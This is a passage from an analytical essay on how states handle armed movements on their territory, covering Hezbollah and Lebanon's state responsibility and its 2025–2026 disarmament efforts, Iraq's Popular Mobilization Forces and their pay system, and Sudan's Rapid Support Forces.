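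Under these rules, Lebanon has a strong case that Hezbollah's attacks were not acts of the Lebanese state. But a cabinet that supervised Hezbollah's operations would come closer to being responsible for them under Article 8, so ministers who cannot stop the movement are legally safer if they know nothing about its plans.

### The duty to prevent attacks

A state can also be responsible for its own failure to act. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters killed 44 British sailors. The International Court of Justice held in the Corfu Channel case (1949) that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. A state may not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Lebanon certainly knew that Hezbollah had rockets in the south, so its defence has always been that it lacked the power to remove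 them.

The Security Council called in Resolution 1559 for foreign forces to leave Lebanon and for militias to disarm, but the Lebanese government did not count Hezbollah as a militia. Resolution 1701 was harder to avoid in that way because it named Hezbollah, calling on it to stop all attacks and on Israel to stop all offensive operations. As Israel withdrew, the Lebanese army and a larger UNIFIL were to deploy in the south, and only they could have weapons between the border and the Litani river. The resolution also barred anyone from supplying arms to Lebanon without the government's consent.

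The resolution did not give UNIFIL the job of disarming Hezbollah by force. The UN troops were there to help the Lebanese army, which was not going to fight Hezbollah. According to Levitt, Lebanese soldiers used their authority to keep UNIFIL out of important areas, while Hezbollah watched the border through an environmental charity called Green Without Borders. In April 2023, Hezbollah put up two tents on the Israeli side of the line. Israel also broke the terms by regularly flying military aircraft over Lebanon.

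Lebanon and Israel signed a framework agreement with the United States on 26 June 2026 (Naharnet, *Full text of Lebanon-Israel framework agreement*). Lebanon promised the complete and verified disarmament of all armed groups. It also rejected any group's claim to use force on its behalf without explicit authorization, which makes an argument under Article 5 or 11 much harder to sustain. Just Security's *The Israel-Lebanon Framework Agreement* (2026) notes that Lebanon negotiated these terms directly, whereas Resolution 1701 came from the Security Council. It also notes that the framework gives UNIFIL no role.

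Manara Magazine's *How the Israel-Lebanon Agreement May Reshape State Responsibility for Armed Non-State Actors* (2026) argues that the agreement makes it difficult for Lebanon to keep claiming incapacity, and that other states would now judge it by what it did to keep its promise. This goes somewhat too far, because a state can promise to disarm a militia without being able to do it. Lebanon asks for international help with the disarmament in the same article of the agreement that contains the promise. Manara Magazine accepts that signing does not make Lebanon automatically liable for every future attack. The agreement does weaken one excuse, that disarming Hezbollah was never Lebanon's policy.

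### How foreign governments drew the line

In July 2012 a bomb killed five Israeli tourists and their driver in the Bulgarian resort of Burgas, and investigators linked it to Hezbollah. A year later the European Union put Hezbollah's "military wing" on its terrorist list but left the party off, so European diplomats could keep meeting Hezbollah's ministers and deputies, and aid to the Lebanese state could continue. Hezbollah's leaders had said that it had no separate wings and that the same leadership directed its political and military work. Because the party could hold the accounts, the listing was more useful for European diplomacy than for freezing money. Britain had made the same distinction but dropped it in 2019.

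The United States treats Hezbollah and the Lebanese state separately. It sanctions the whole movement but has given the Lebanese army more than $3 billion since 2006, in the hope that a stronger army would reduce Hezbollah's role. American officials reaffirmed their support for the army at talks in June 2026, according to the Jewish Virtual Library (2026), and the EU had just approved €100 million for it, as EEAS's *Lebanon-Israel* (2026) reports. For most of those twenty years, Western governments gained a partner in the army, but it was unwilling to confront Hezbollah. Under the framework agreement, new American aid depends on verified results.

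Both policies gave Hezbollah some protection. Foreign governments that wanted to keep Lebanon from collapsing had to fund institutions where the movement had ministers and allies. In 2006 Hezbollah also benefited from Lebanon having a recognized government. That government had not started the war, but it could address the Security Council, ask for a ceasefire and negotiate the resolution that ended the fighting, which an armed group could not do.

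The same connection put the whole country at risk. In 2006 the head of Israel's Northern Command, Udi Adam, said that "this affair is between Israel and the State of Lebanon" and that everything inside Lebanon was a legitimate target. Globes' *Olmert: We will continue to pursue Hizbullah leaders* reported that after the ceasefire Olmert announced there was "no longer a state within a state" and said he would hold the Lebanese government responsible for whatever happened on its territory. By treating Lebanon as the enemy, Israel meant to turn the Lebanese against Hezbollah, or at least to make their government act, but within two years Hezbollah had its veto in the cabinet.

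By 2026 Israel had reversed its formal position. In the framework agreement, it attributes its military action "solely" to the attacks and threats of armed groups, especially Hezbollah, and treats the Lebanese government as a partner against them. The change matters legally because Israel no longer describes Hezbollah's attacks as Lebanon's, but it has done less for people from the south. Under the agreement, reconstruction and the safe return of civilians to the first two zones begin only after confirmation that the armed groups there are gone, so villagers must wait for both if Hezbollah refuses to disarm.

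That summer, as Israeli troops kept demolishing buildings in the south, Hezbollah said the Lebanese state bore "primary responsibility" for the continuing attacks, L'Orient Today reported. It added that if the authorities could not do their duty, they should at least not stop residents of the south from defending themselves.

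## What happens when the state legalizes and pays an armed movement?

Iraq passed a law making the Popular Mobilization Forces (PMF) part of its armed forces, and it paid their fighters' wages. Sudan did the same for the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force that grew out of militias in Darfur. Lebanon never did either for Hezbollah. In late 2026, Iraq's prime minister was still asking militias with fighters on the PMF payroll to give up their weapons, and Sudan's army had been at war with the RSF for more than three years.

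### Iraq's mobilization of 2014

In the summer of 2014 the Islamic State captured about a third of Iraq, and much of the Iraqi army fled. Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, the country's most senior Shia cleric, called on men to enlist in the state's security forces. According to Renad Mansour's *Networks of power* (2021), a study for Chatham House, thousands instead queued to join Shia armed groups, most of which already existed. The prime minister, Nouri al-Maliki, then put these groups under a new Popular Mobilization Forces (PMF) Commission. He had relied on seven of them before the crisis.

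In November 2016 parliament recognized the PMF as "an independent military formation as part of the Iraqi armed forces", linked to the commander-in-chief, who is the prime minister. The wording didn't make clear how a force could be both independent and part of the armed forces. An executive order in 2019 specified some of the structure, including brigades of 3,000 fighters and directorates for finance, legal affairs and internal security.

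The commission's president, Faleh al-Fayadh, had the same rank as a civilian minister but few staff of his own. In practice, Abu Mahdi al-Muhandis, the founder of Kata'eb Hezbollah, the Iraqi militia closest to Iran, ran the PMF until January 2020. That month, an American air strike near Baghdad airport killed him and Qasem Soleimani, the general who handled Iran's dealings with such groups.

### Who decides which fighters get paid?

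The PMF had more than 150,000 personnel and a budget of $2.6 billion in 2020. Iraq's three-year budget of 2023 provided for about 238,000 members, and press reports have since put the annual cost at around $3.5 billion. Around 2020 an unmarried fighter earned about $800 a month and a married one $922.

Mansour traced how the money reached the fighters. An accountant in each brigade sends the commission a list of names. Two managers at the commission are supposed to review it, but in practice senior PMF leaders decide which groups get paid. The commission then sends the finance ministry a total without names. The ministry checks only that this total matches the budget, then asks the central bank to transfer the money. Most fighters receive their pay on an electronic card, but Kata'eb Hezbollah prefers to pay its men through currency exchange offices.

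The finance ministry therefore pays for an army without knowing who is in it, which gives the leaders who approve the lists a great deal of power. One of Sistani's representatives said in 2016 that his side had received only 4,800 of the 14,500 salaries it expected. Saraya al-Salam, the cleric Muqtada al-Sadr's militia, put forward more than 20,000 recruits in the same period, and PMF administrators accepted 3,000. Both groups were rivals of the Iran-aligned leaders who controlled the money.

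Commanders could also use pay to discipline individual fighters. A father in Nassiriya whose sons served in the PMF told researchers that men who refused orders would lose their government salaries. The state had meant the salaries to tie fighters to itself, but fighters depended on their commanders to keep getting paid.

### Parties, posts and companies

Iraqi law bars a political party from being an armed organization or working with one. PMF groups avoided this ban by giving their political wings different names. Asa'ib Ahl al-Haq, which split from Sadr's movement, ran for parliament as Sadiqoun, and Qais al-Khazali led both. In the 2018 election, an alliance of PMF parties called Fateh won 48 seats. Badr took 22 of these and Sadiqoun took 15, up from one. Within a week in September, deputies from other lists joined Fateh and brought its total to about 60. One of them was al-Fayadh, who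 had run on Prime Minister Haider al-Abadi's list.

The PMF's deputies then helped secure state funding for the force. Muhandis negotiated its budget with the government and worked with Fateh to get it through parliament. The allocation for 2019 rose by a fifth, to $2.16 billion. Hezbollah's deputies never had to get military funding through parliament, because the movement's military budget came from Iran.

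PMF groups also placed their members in the civil service. About 5,000 senior posts in Iraq go to party nominees, who often answer to their party before their minister. Some people held state and PMF posts at once. Abu Dergham al-Maturi, for example, was deputy commander of the federal police while he led a PMF brigade. The parties usually bargained over such jobs, but in Ninewa province, local sources said a candidate for head of education arrived at the office with PMF fighters and told the incumbent to resign. The incumbent refused, but the education ministry soon replaced him with the candidate.

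The force has other sources of income. At Safra, the largest checkpoint in Diyala province, PMF groups worked with army officers and the governor to charge trucks $100 to $500 each, at times collecting $20,000 a day. Iraq's finance minister said in 2020 that the government expected about $9 billion a year in customs revenue but received at most $1 billion. Parties, businesspeople, officials and armed groups of many kinds shared the rest, so the missing $8 billion doesn't measure the PMF's earnings.

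In 2022 the Iraqi cabinet approved a company for the PMF, the Muhandis General Company, which can take public building contracts. The US Treasury sanctioned it in October 2025, saying Kata'eb Hezbollah controlled it and used subcontractors to divert government money. As with Hezbollah's contracts in Lebanon, the company is publicly known, but the account of where its profits go comes from a hostile government.

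### Mansour's networks

Mansour concluded that the PMF is a set of networks connected to the rest of the Iraqi state rather than a single organization. He interviewed recruits in 2014 and then, over several years, fighters, officials and commanders, including Muhandis in 2018. He also drew on interviews and focus groups with residents of several provinces. One resident, a tribal leader in Kirkuk, accused the PMF of blackmail but still went to it first when he was in trouble. Mansour used this material to trace who worked with whom across the PMF's brigades, the ministries and the checkpoints.

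Mansour sorted the groups using a scheme from the political scientist Paul Staniland, who classifies armed organizations by how closely their leaders are tied to one another and to a base of supporters.

| Type of network | Ties among leaders | Ties to supporters | Example in the PMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | Strong | Strong | None; Muhandis tried to build one |
| Vanguard | Strong | Weak | Kata'eb Hezbollah |
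| Parochial | Weak | Strong | Saraya al-Salam, Asa'ib Ahl al-Haq, Badr since 2003 |
| Fragmented | Weak | Weak | None named |

The best evidence for his conclusion is that a PMF brigade disobeyed Muhandis, the force's most powerful leader. In August 2019 he told Brigade 30, a unit from the Shabak minority, to leave the plains near Mosul, where it ran a lucrative checkpoint on the road to Erbil. The brigade refused, and Muhandis let it keep the checkpoint. If he could not move the brigade, a prime minister who commanded the PMF on paper had little chance of doing so.

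Kata'eb Hezbollah behaved very differently after Muhandis died. Its leaders quickly set up several new armed groups to avenge him, and one of these claimed that Kata'eb Hezbollah had given it 2,500 fighters. None of the new groups had any official link to the PMF Commission, so the Commission could deny responsibility for what they did. Kata'eb Hezbollah's leaders could keep some men on the state payroll while others fought under names the state had never registered.

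Hisham al-Hashimi, an Iraqi researcher and a friend of Mansour's, depended on a militia leader's personal influence for protection. In late 2019 members of PMF networks spread word that Hashimi had criticized the force for attacking protesters, and he began to receive death threats. He went to Khazali, who ended the threats with a phone call. After the strike on Muhandis, Khazali went into hiding, Hashimi lost his protection, and groups linked to Kata'eb Hezbollah renewed the threats. Gunmen killed Hashimi outside his home in July 2020.

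Mansour inferred the networks from interviews, many of them anonymous, rather than from a measured sample of relationships. He writes that a very high percentage of people in each network connect it to other groups, but he gives no count. Almost any two powerful Iraqis have some connection, so a network can be used to explain too much. His more specific claims are easier to check, and the government's talks with the militias in 2026 tested one of them.

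### Is "hybrid" the wrong word?

Mansour helped develop the concept of the hybrid actor and later criticized it. In *Look at the State, Not the Hybrid Actors*, a conversation between Cambanis and Mansour, he argues that people who use the term question the groups but take the state for granted. Calling the PMF half inside the state assumes that the state consists of formal institutions such as ministries and parliament. In Iraq, he says, these institutions often have limited power, and parties and private deals determine much of what happens. Someone who runs a party's economic office may have more state power than a minister. On this view, the PMF is one of the bodies that make up the state.

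Cambanis largely agrees, and says the concept has reached the limit of its usefulness. He compares the force to the New York Police Department, which has more than 35,000 uniformed officers and also belongs only loosely to the central state. He considers the two similar types of institution, though not exact equivalents.

The comparison also suggests a reply to Mansour. New York's mayor can dismiss the police commissioner, and the department's officers will obey the replacement. No Iraqi prime minister could expect Kata'eb Hezbollah's fighters to obey a replacement for their commander. Mansour is right that power in Iraq often lies outside formal offices, and a study of those offices alone would miss most of it. But people who share control of the same state can still have separate armies, and the word "hybrid" identifies the ones who do. The word is useful for explaining who commands the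 weapons, but much less useful for explaining who gets a contract or a job, since unarmed Iraqi parties get those in similar ways.

### Iraq since 2025

In 2025 parliament considered a bill to replace the short law of 2016. It would have made the PMF a more permanent institution, with its own military academy and a head of ministerial rank. The United States objected that the bill would entrench armed groups and Iranian influence, and Shia parties disagreed among themselves about it. The government withdrew the bill in August, so the PMF kept its status and budget under the old law.

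The election of 11 November 2025 strengthened some of the militias' parties. Prime Minister Mohammed Shia al-Sudani's list came first with 46 of 329 seats, but Sadiqoun won more than 25, well above its total in 2018. In December parliament elected a Sadiqoun member, Adnan Faihan, as first deputy speaker. A new prime minister, Ali al-Zaidi, took office only in May 2026.

Al-Zaidi promised to bring all weapons under state control by 30 September, the date set for the last American troops to leave. He had an early success with Saraya al-Salam. In June, Mahmoud (2026) reported in *Iraq links militia disarmament to September deadline for US-led coalition withdrawal* that its members had held a ceremony in Samarra to mark leaving Sadr's movement and joining the state's forces.

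The other militias did not follow. Arab News' *Can Iraq rein in Iran-backed armed factions before Sept. 30 deadline?* (2026) described new attacks that summer blamed on Iran-aligned groups, and a government that could not fully enforce its authority. In August al-Zaidi asked for a draft law on the militias' weapons. Mahmoud (2026), in *Iraqi PM seeks legal cover to bring Iran-backed militia weapons under state*, expected the law to have difficulty passing.

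By late September the government had replaced the deadline with a negotiated plan. Ynet's *Iraq PM gives Iran-backed militias until June 2027 to disarm and disband* (2026) describes the stages, citing al-Zaidi's interview with The New York Times. The militias would stop their attacks for 90 days in return for assurances that American forces would not target them. They would then hand over their weapons and disband by 30 June 2027. Their fighters could join the PMF "as individuals", and any group still operating under its own name would be an outlaw.

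The hard-line militias Kata'eb Hezbollah and Harakat al-Nujaba refused to disarm. They said they needed weapons as long as foreign troops remained in Iraq, including Turkish forces in the north as well as the Americans. Lebanon's Hezbollah had used the Shebaa Farms in much the same way to justify keeping its weapons. Prime Minister al-Zaidi was also trying to get the Turkish troops out, but Turkey linked their departure to the removal of Kurdish armed groups. Ben Ari (2026) reports in *'It's still an American occupation'* that even factions willing to negotiate wanted until the end of 2027, while hard-liners demanded sweeping concessions. In *No deadline for disarming militias this year, says Iraqi Prime Minister's aide*, Shehadi (2026) reports that an aide to al-Zaidi said in November there was no deadline for disarmament that year, and that security chiefs accused two militias of resisting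 the talks for "personal interests".

These events partly support Mansour's 2021 prediction. He expected parochial groups such as Saraya al-Salam to respond to offers of money and reform because they have voters to satisfy. He expected vanguard groups such as Kata'eb Hezbollah to rely on conflict and Iran. Nujaba fits the prediction less well, because it came out of the same Sadrist network as Saraya al-Salam and still refused. A group's origins seem to matter less here than its present ties to Iran.

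Al-Zaidi's plan also shows how little the 2016 law had settled. He was offering Kata'eb Hezbollah's men places in the PMF, which had already been paying them for years, but now they would have to join one by one. The state had legalized the militias as whole brigades under their existing commanders, and ten years later the prime minister was trying to separate the fighters from those commanders.

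### How Sudan legalized the Rapid Support Forces

Sudan's Rapid Support Forces (RSF) came from the Janjaweed, Arab militias that the government of Omar al-Bashir armed to fight rebels in Darfur from 2003. In 2013 the government regrouped some of them as the RSF under the intelligence service. Their commander was Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, usually known as Hemedti. Bashir wanted a force that would fight in distant provinces and could protect him from a coup by his own army.

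Sudan's parliament passed the Rapid Support Forces Act in January 2017. The act made the RSF part of the armed forces under the president's authority, but Dagalo kept his own command, recruits and finances. In July 2019, after Bashir fell, the new military ruler, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, further weakened the link to the army by removing an article that had made the RSF subject to the law governing the army. Burhan needed Dagalo's support then, but less than four years later the two men were at war.

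Gold gave the RSF an income that the finance ministry did not control. In late 2017 its fighters arrested Musa Hilal, a rival militia leader, and took over the gold mines at Jebel Amer in North Darfur. Al-Junaid, a company owned by Dagalo's family, mined and traded gold, much of which went to Dubai. The RSF also earned money by sending fighters to Yemen for the coalition led by Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Dagalo could use this money to buy vehicles and recruit men regardless of what the state budget allowed him.

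In April 2019, after months of protests, the army and the RSF removed Bashir. Burhan led the military council that took over, with Dagalo as his deputy. On 3 June security forces led by the RSF attacked a protest camp in Khartoum and killed more than 100 people. The generals nevertheless agreed in August to share power with civilian groups in a new Sovereignty Council. Dagalo, a militia commander from Darfur, became its deputy chairman, one of the highest offices in the state. In October 2021 he and Burhan overthrew the civilians in the government.

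### The dispute over absorption

The coup brought more protests and cost Sudan foreign aid. In December 2022 the generals signed a framework agreement with civilian parties that promised civilian rule and a single national army. The agreement left the terms for merging the RSF into the army to later talks. The army wanted the merger finished in about two years, while Dagalo asked for ten. They also disagreed about who would command the RSF until then. The army wanted the RSF to answer to the army's commander, Burhan. Dagalo wanted to answer to a civilian head of state, which would have kept him Burhan's equal.

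Both men had reasons to distrust any compromise. Dagalo could not have got his brigades back if Burhan broke his promises after they merged into the army. Burhan risked giving a rival with his own gold ten years to grow stronger. Both sides moved troops towards the capital as the talks stalled, and fighting began in Khartoum on 15 April 2023. Each accused the other of firing first. The immediate cause was the dispute over absorbing Dagalo's forces into the army, but the two generals were also competing to rule the country.

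In September 2023 Burhan dissolved the RSF by decree and repealed the 2017 law. This made no visible difference to the fighting. Lebanon's 2026 ban on Hezbollah's military activities had as little effect.

### Where Sudan's war stands

The army recaptured Khartoum in March 2025. Late that year the RSF took El-Fasher, the army's last major stronghold in Darfur, after an 18-month siege, and its fighters carried out ethnic killings, mass executions and sexual violence, according to Arab News' *Humanitarian disaster looms in Sudan as Rapid Support Forces encircle El-Obeid* (2026). By June 2026 the RSF was threatening El-Obeid, the largest city in the Kordofan region, where about 500,000 civilians were at immediate risk.

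The RSF had also set up its own government. Xinhua's *UN Security Council alarmed at military buildup around Sudan's El Obeid* (2026) reports that in June the Security Council repeated its rejection of any parallel authority in areas the RSF held. The RSF had been a hybrid actor between 2017 and 2023, but now that it ran territory in opposition to the central government, it was closer to a breakaway administration.

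In July the army took the highway from Khartoum to El-Obeid, and the next day Dagalo told his fighters to consider themselves "unleashed", according to AFP's *Sudan RSF leader 'unleashes' fighters after army gains in Kordofan* (2026). The RSF then increased its attacks in Blue Nile state, in the south-east, together with a rebel group, the Sudan People's Liberation Movement-North. They reportedly forced the army out of the towns of El Kurmuk and Geisan. For that claim, allAfrica's *Sudan Battlefield Shifts As RSF Intensifies Operations in Blue Nile* (2026) relies on one Sudanese security expert, who also said the attackers had support from bases in two neighbouring countries.

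In the first two weeks of November, the army and its allies, who include former Darfur rebels, seized more than 30 villages and towns in Kordofan and came close to En Nahud, an important RSF position on the road to Darfur. Al-Ghwell (2026), in *En Nahud and the beginning of the end of Sudan’s war*, saw these gains as a possible turning point. Hendawi (2026), in *Sudan war grinds on with RSF seeking to stretch SAF's resources thin*, was more cautious, describing a slow army advance in the west while the RSF made gradual gains in the south-east. The cautious reading fits the year better, because each side had repeatedly answered a loss on one front with an attack on another. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) likewise compared the conflict to a war of attrition, sustained by foreign support and arms.

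Peace talks had made little progress. The army insisted that any American peace plan require the RSF to withdraw from the cities, a demand that had blocked earlier efforts (The Jerusalem Post, *RSF must withdraw from Sudan under US's peace plan, Sudan army says*). In early November the UN envoy was still waiting to meet the political bloc allied with the RSF and hoped to do so before Christmas (Ncube, 2026, *Sudan Peace Envoy Awaits Paramilitary Talks*).

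### What the law and the pay changed

Legal status made both forces richer and more respectable. A PMF identity card helps its holder through state checkpoints, and the families of dead PMF fighters receive public money and sometimes land. Iraq's treasury pays the PMF's wages, so they do not depend on Iranian cash as Hezbollah's do. The wages also make the PMF hard to abolish, because a government that stopped paying them would anger a very large number of families.

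By making the PMF part of the armed forces, Iraq's parliament also made it much harder for the state to deny responsibility when a registered PMF brigade attacks someone. Lebanon, by contrast, can deny responsibility for Hezbollah's raids. The unregistered groups that appeared after Muhandis's death were useful partly because Iraq could disown them.

Neither law gave the government control over the commanders. Iraq's prime minister and Sudan's president gained formal authority over forces whose leaders still chose the recruits, gave the orders and had other sources of money. The Iraqi government paid the PMF in a lump sum and let its leaders choose who received the money, giving up influence it might have had through public pay. Gold made Sudan's RSF much less dependent on public money.

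It is less clear why absorption led to war in Sudan but to postponed deadlines in Iraq. Dagalo and his family controlled the whole RSF, so a merger threatened to take everything from him at once, and the RSF was strong enough to fight the army for the capital. The PMF's leaders are rivals who share parliament and the ministries with other parties, and each has something to lose if the political system collapses. Iraq's government has also avoided a confrontation so far by postponing the deadline whenever the militias refused. Two cases are too few to explain the difference, and the outcome in Iraq is still undecided.

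Al-Zaidi's plan to enlist fighters one by one addresses the right problem, but its effect will depend heavily on the payroll. If the finance ministry still receives a total without the fighters' names, former militia commanders could keep deciding who gets paid after their militias officially disband.

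## Can the host state take its authority back? Lebanon since 2024

In 2021 Khatib judged that nobody could reverse Hezbollah's hold on Lebanon while the country's political system lasted. That system is still in place, as Lebanon still divides its offices among religious communities and has kept the constitution that followed Taif. Yet on 1 December 2026, a cabinet that included two Hezbollah ministers sent the country's highest criminal court the case of 13 people accused of moving Hezbollah's explosives, and Hezbollah could not prevent it. The years since 2024 are therefore a fair test of Khatib's judgement, although much of the change began with Israel's army rather than with Lebanese politicians.

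### What Hezbollah lost in 2024

On 17 September 2024 thousands of pagers that Hezbollah had given its members exploded almost simultaneously, and its walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Israel had hidden explosives in both. On 27 September Israeli aircraft bombed Hezbollah's underground headquarters in Beirut's southern suburbs and killed Hassan Nasrallah, its leader for 32 years. Israel killed his expected successor, Hashem Safieddine, a week later, and its troops invaded southern Lebanon. By the ceasefire of 27 November, the fighting since October 2023 had killed about 4,000 people in Lebanon.

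The ceasefire required Hezbollah to leave the area south of the Litani river, the Lebanese army to move in, and Israel to withdraw within 60 days. Israel kept five hilltop positions and went on bombing what it said were Hezbollah targets.

Eleven days after the ceasefire, rebels took Damascus and Bashar al-Assad fled. Hezbollah lost its land route for Iranian weapons through Syria, and Syria's new rulers had fought it for years. But some smuggling continued. In October 2026, Lebanese troops stopped 200 kilograms of explosives on the way from Syria to the border town of al-Qasr.

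Lebanese officials have acknowledged how much these defeats mattered. Ya Libnan's *Can Lebanon now disarm Hezbollah after the shift in balance of power* (2026), a reprinted Arab News article, quotes a senior official who admitted that the government had held back while Hezbollah was stronger because it feared the reaction. He said the government's later decisions would have been impossible without foreign pressure and the change in the balance of power. He also said new appointments in the army and security agencies had reduced Hezbollah's influence.

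### A cabinet without a veto

Lebanon had been without a president since October 2022. On 9 January 2025 the army commander, Joseph Aoun (no relation to the former president Michel Aoun), received 71 votes in parliament's first ballot, 15 short of the two thirds he needed. Hezbollah and Amal, which had about 30 deputies between them, withheld their votes. Their representatives met Aoun during a break of about two hours, and he won the second ballot with 99 votes. The two parties could probably have prolonged the vacancy, but they needed Israel to leave the south and foreign governments to pay for rebuilding, and neither was likely while Lebanon had no president.

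Nawaf Salam, then president of the International Court of Justice, became prime minister and formed a cabinet of 24 in February. Hezbollah and Amal chose four of the ministers, well short of the nine needed for a blocking third. The Free Patriotic Movement and Marada, whose ministers had helped Hezbollah in earlier cabinets, had none. The president and prime minister chose the fifth Shia minister, Fadi Makki. If the other four resigned, the cabinet would still have a Shia member, which would weaken any claim that it had lost its legitimacy.

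The cabinet dropped the "army, people, resistance" formula from its ministerial statement and committed itself to a state monopoly on weapons. Hezbollah's deputies voted confidence in the cabinet. They presumably preferred two ministries in a government they could not block to none at all, but this required them to endorse a programme that withdrew the state's permission for their movement to fight.

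In February 2025 the government stopped flights from Iran to Beirut, which Israel said were carrying cash for Hezbollah. Hezbollah's supporters blocked the airport road, but the government did not back down. It had done so in 2008, when a dispute over the airport helped to set off fighting.

### The decision on arms and the army's plan

On 5 August 2025 the cabinet told the army to draw up a plan for bringing all weapons under state control by the end of the year. Two days later the cabinet endorsed the aims of an American proposal, which paired Hezbollah's disarmament with an Israeli withdrawal and an end to Israeli attacks. Ministers from both Shia parties walked out. Hezbollah said it would treat the decision as if it did not exist, and its new leader, Naim Qassem, warned of civil war.

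The army presented its plan on 5 September, and the Shia ministers walked out again. The cabinet "welcomed" the plan, kept its details secret and said the army would carry it out within its limited means. It announced no new final deadline. Salam could therefore say that disarmament was under way, while Hezbollah's allies could say that nobody had ordered the army to take the weapons by a fixed date. The Shia ministers did not stop the policy, but their objections may have helped to soften it.

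The plan went area by area, starting south of the Litani and moving north. The south was the easiest place to begin politically, because Hezbollah had already accepted the ceasefire terms there. But the work was dangerous, and in August 2025 six soldiers died when munitions exploded at a depot they were clearing near Tyre.

On 8 January 2026 the army announced that it had achieved the first phase's aims, except in places that Israeli troops still held. Israel called this encouraging but far from sufficient. The two governments disagreed partly because the army could report what it had removed but not how much was left. It had taken over positions and destroyed the depots and tunnels it found, but it had refused Israeli requests to search private homes because it feared a clash with residents. This left a verification gap, which is the difference between what an official signs and what that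 official can check.

The army told the cabinet in February that the second phase, between the Litani and the Awali river further north, would take at least four months and perhaps eight. Hezbollah refused to give up weapons there, arguing that the ceasefire applied only to the south. War broke out again two weeks later.

### The ban, the second war and the framework

On 2 March 2026, two days after Israel and the United States attacked Iran, Hezbollah fired rockets into northern Israel. Within hours, the Lebanese government declared all of the movement's military activities illegal, according to ABC News' *Lebanon's PM vows investigation after explosives-laden truck seized at checkpoint* (2026), an Associated Press report. Hezbollah still had two ministers when the government imposed this ban, which went further than the cabinet's response in 2006, when it disowned a single raid.

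The ban did not stop the war, which lasted three months by the Associated Press's count and killed nearly 4,000 people in Lebanon. An April ceasefire did not settle it. Israel invaded again and occupied a swathe of the south (Waked and Gebeily 2026, *Hezbollah supporters protest in Beirut for second evening*). The war also cast doubt on the army's January announcement. Hezbollah has used drones guided by fibre-optic cable against the occupying troops, so it either kept or brought back weapons within reach of the area the army had cleared. It may have launched some of them from north of the river, so the drones alone do not prove that the army missed depots in the south.

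Lebanon then negotiated directly with Israel. Two days before the framework agreement of 26 June, Salam called the talks "the least costly path for Lebanon", according to Naharnet's *Salam* (2026). He wanted Israel to withdraw completely, this time without keeping any hilltops, and to release Lebanese captives. He also said that Lebanon was 36 years late in extending the state's authority over its territory, which Taif had required.

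The agreement gave Salam a route to an Israeli withdrawal, but the withdrawal depended on the disarmament his government had been unable to complete. By September he was asking the United States for more even-handed treatment. Naharnet's *Salam says Rubio was 'very understanding' during Washington meeting* (2026) reports that he told the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, that both sides had to carry out the agreement reciprocally. He called disarming Hezbollah "a Lebanese demand above all else" but complained that while it takes two to tango, "we are three today", apparently referring to Israel's occupation.

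### The truck at Dahr al-Baidar

The ban's clearest result was the seizure of explosives from a truck at the Dahr al-Baidar police checkpoint, on the mountain road between the Beqaa Valley and Beirut. Reuters dates the seizure to 5 October 2026, while the Lebanese newspaper An-Nahar put the arrests a day earlier. Judicial officials told the Associated Press that the truck carried 780 kilograms of explosives, including 250 of TNT and 250 of C4, a plastic explosive. Other reports gave about half a ton, the combined weight of the TNT and C4, so they may have left out the rest of the load.

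The two men in the truck said they had orders to take the C4 from Baalbek to a man south of Beirut, whom they knew only as Zulfiqar. Many Lebanese feared an assassination, since killers had used C4 in several earlier political murders. Hezbollah at first declined to comment. On 15 October one of its deputies said the explosives belonged to the movement and were meant for use against Israel, and asked for them back, according to *Hezbollah claims the confiscated explosives were meant to attack Israel* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan. Hezbollah was asking the state to return weapons that the state had declared illegal, which makes sense only if the ban of 2 March does not count.

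The justice ministry wanted to move the case to the Judicial Council, Lebanon's highest court for national security crimes. On 22 October the cabinet postponed the decision, and this time the ministers of the Lebanese Forces, who oppose Hezbollah, walked out. Libnanews' *Explosifs de Dahr el-Baïdar* (2026) credits talks between President Aoun, Salam and Amal's leader, Nabih Berri, with keeping the government together. A week later prosecutors charged 13 people in the military court.

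Hezbollah also approached the prosecutors directly. Naharnet's *Hezbollah delegation visits Justice Palace to press over explosives case* (2026) reports that in early November the head of Hezbollah's liaison unit, a deputy and a lawyer told the state prosecutor that any conviction would amount to "cutting off the hand of the resistance". The visit does not seem to have changed anything.

On 1 December the cabinet referred the case to the council, whose rulings are final. The decision covers anyone the investigation finds was involved, so it could include the people who gave the two men their orders. According to *Lebanon sees second evening of pro-Hezbollah protests*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, no government had taken such a step against Hezbollah before.

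### The walkout and the protests

Thousands of Hezbollah supporters had gathered near the presidential palace before the meeting. When Hezbollah's two ministers walked out, Amal's two objected to the referral but stayed. The Iranian state broadcaster PressTV reported in *Hezbollah ministers walk out as Lebanese government moves against resistance* (2026) that the cabinet then passed the referral without a vote, so Amal did not have to vote against either the government or its ally Hezbollah.

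The walkout could not have stopped the meeting, because 22 of the 24 ministers remained and only 16 had to be present. If Amal had joined, 20 would still have remained. Amal's decision to stay mattered more to the argument that a cabinet needs the consent of every large community. Hezbollah and Amal had paralysed the government by leaving together in 2021, but when they left together in August 2025, the cabinet went ahead. By December 2026, Hezbollah could no longer claim that all the Shia parties had left.

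Berri told An-Nahar that he made his choice because "conditions in Lebanon and the region have changed". He said Amal's ministers would not resign and the two sides could fight the matter out "through politics, arguments and law", according to Naharnet's *Berri rejects street escalation, vows Amal ministers will not quit* (2026). He had reportedly refused to receive the head of Hezbollah's parliamentary bloc before the session. People close to him told a newspaper critical of Hezbollah that he "does not work for Hezbollah", and pointed to the destroyed Shia towns and the many displaced families, according to Naharnet's *Berri 'doesn't work for Hezbollah', won't lead country to 'ruin', sources say* (2026). But Berri has not broken with Hezbollah. He has said that nobody can isolate the Shia, and he still wants to avoid a split within the community.

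That evening Hezbollah's supporters blocked roads across Beirut with burning tyres, and men on mopeds closed the road to the airport. Xinhua's *Clashes continue as Hezbollah supporters protest over explosives case* (2026) reports that on the second day protesters threw stones and petrol bombs at soldiers outside the prime minister's offices, and the soldiers responded with tear gas. A car struck and killed a soldier, Sergeant Wissam Ali, near the airport road. A security official told the Associated Press that the driver was wanted in an unrelated case and was trying to escape a checkpoint, so Ali's death was probably not a Hezbollah attack. By 5 December, according to Salam, more than 80 soldiers and police had been injured.

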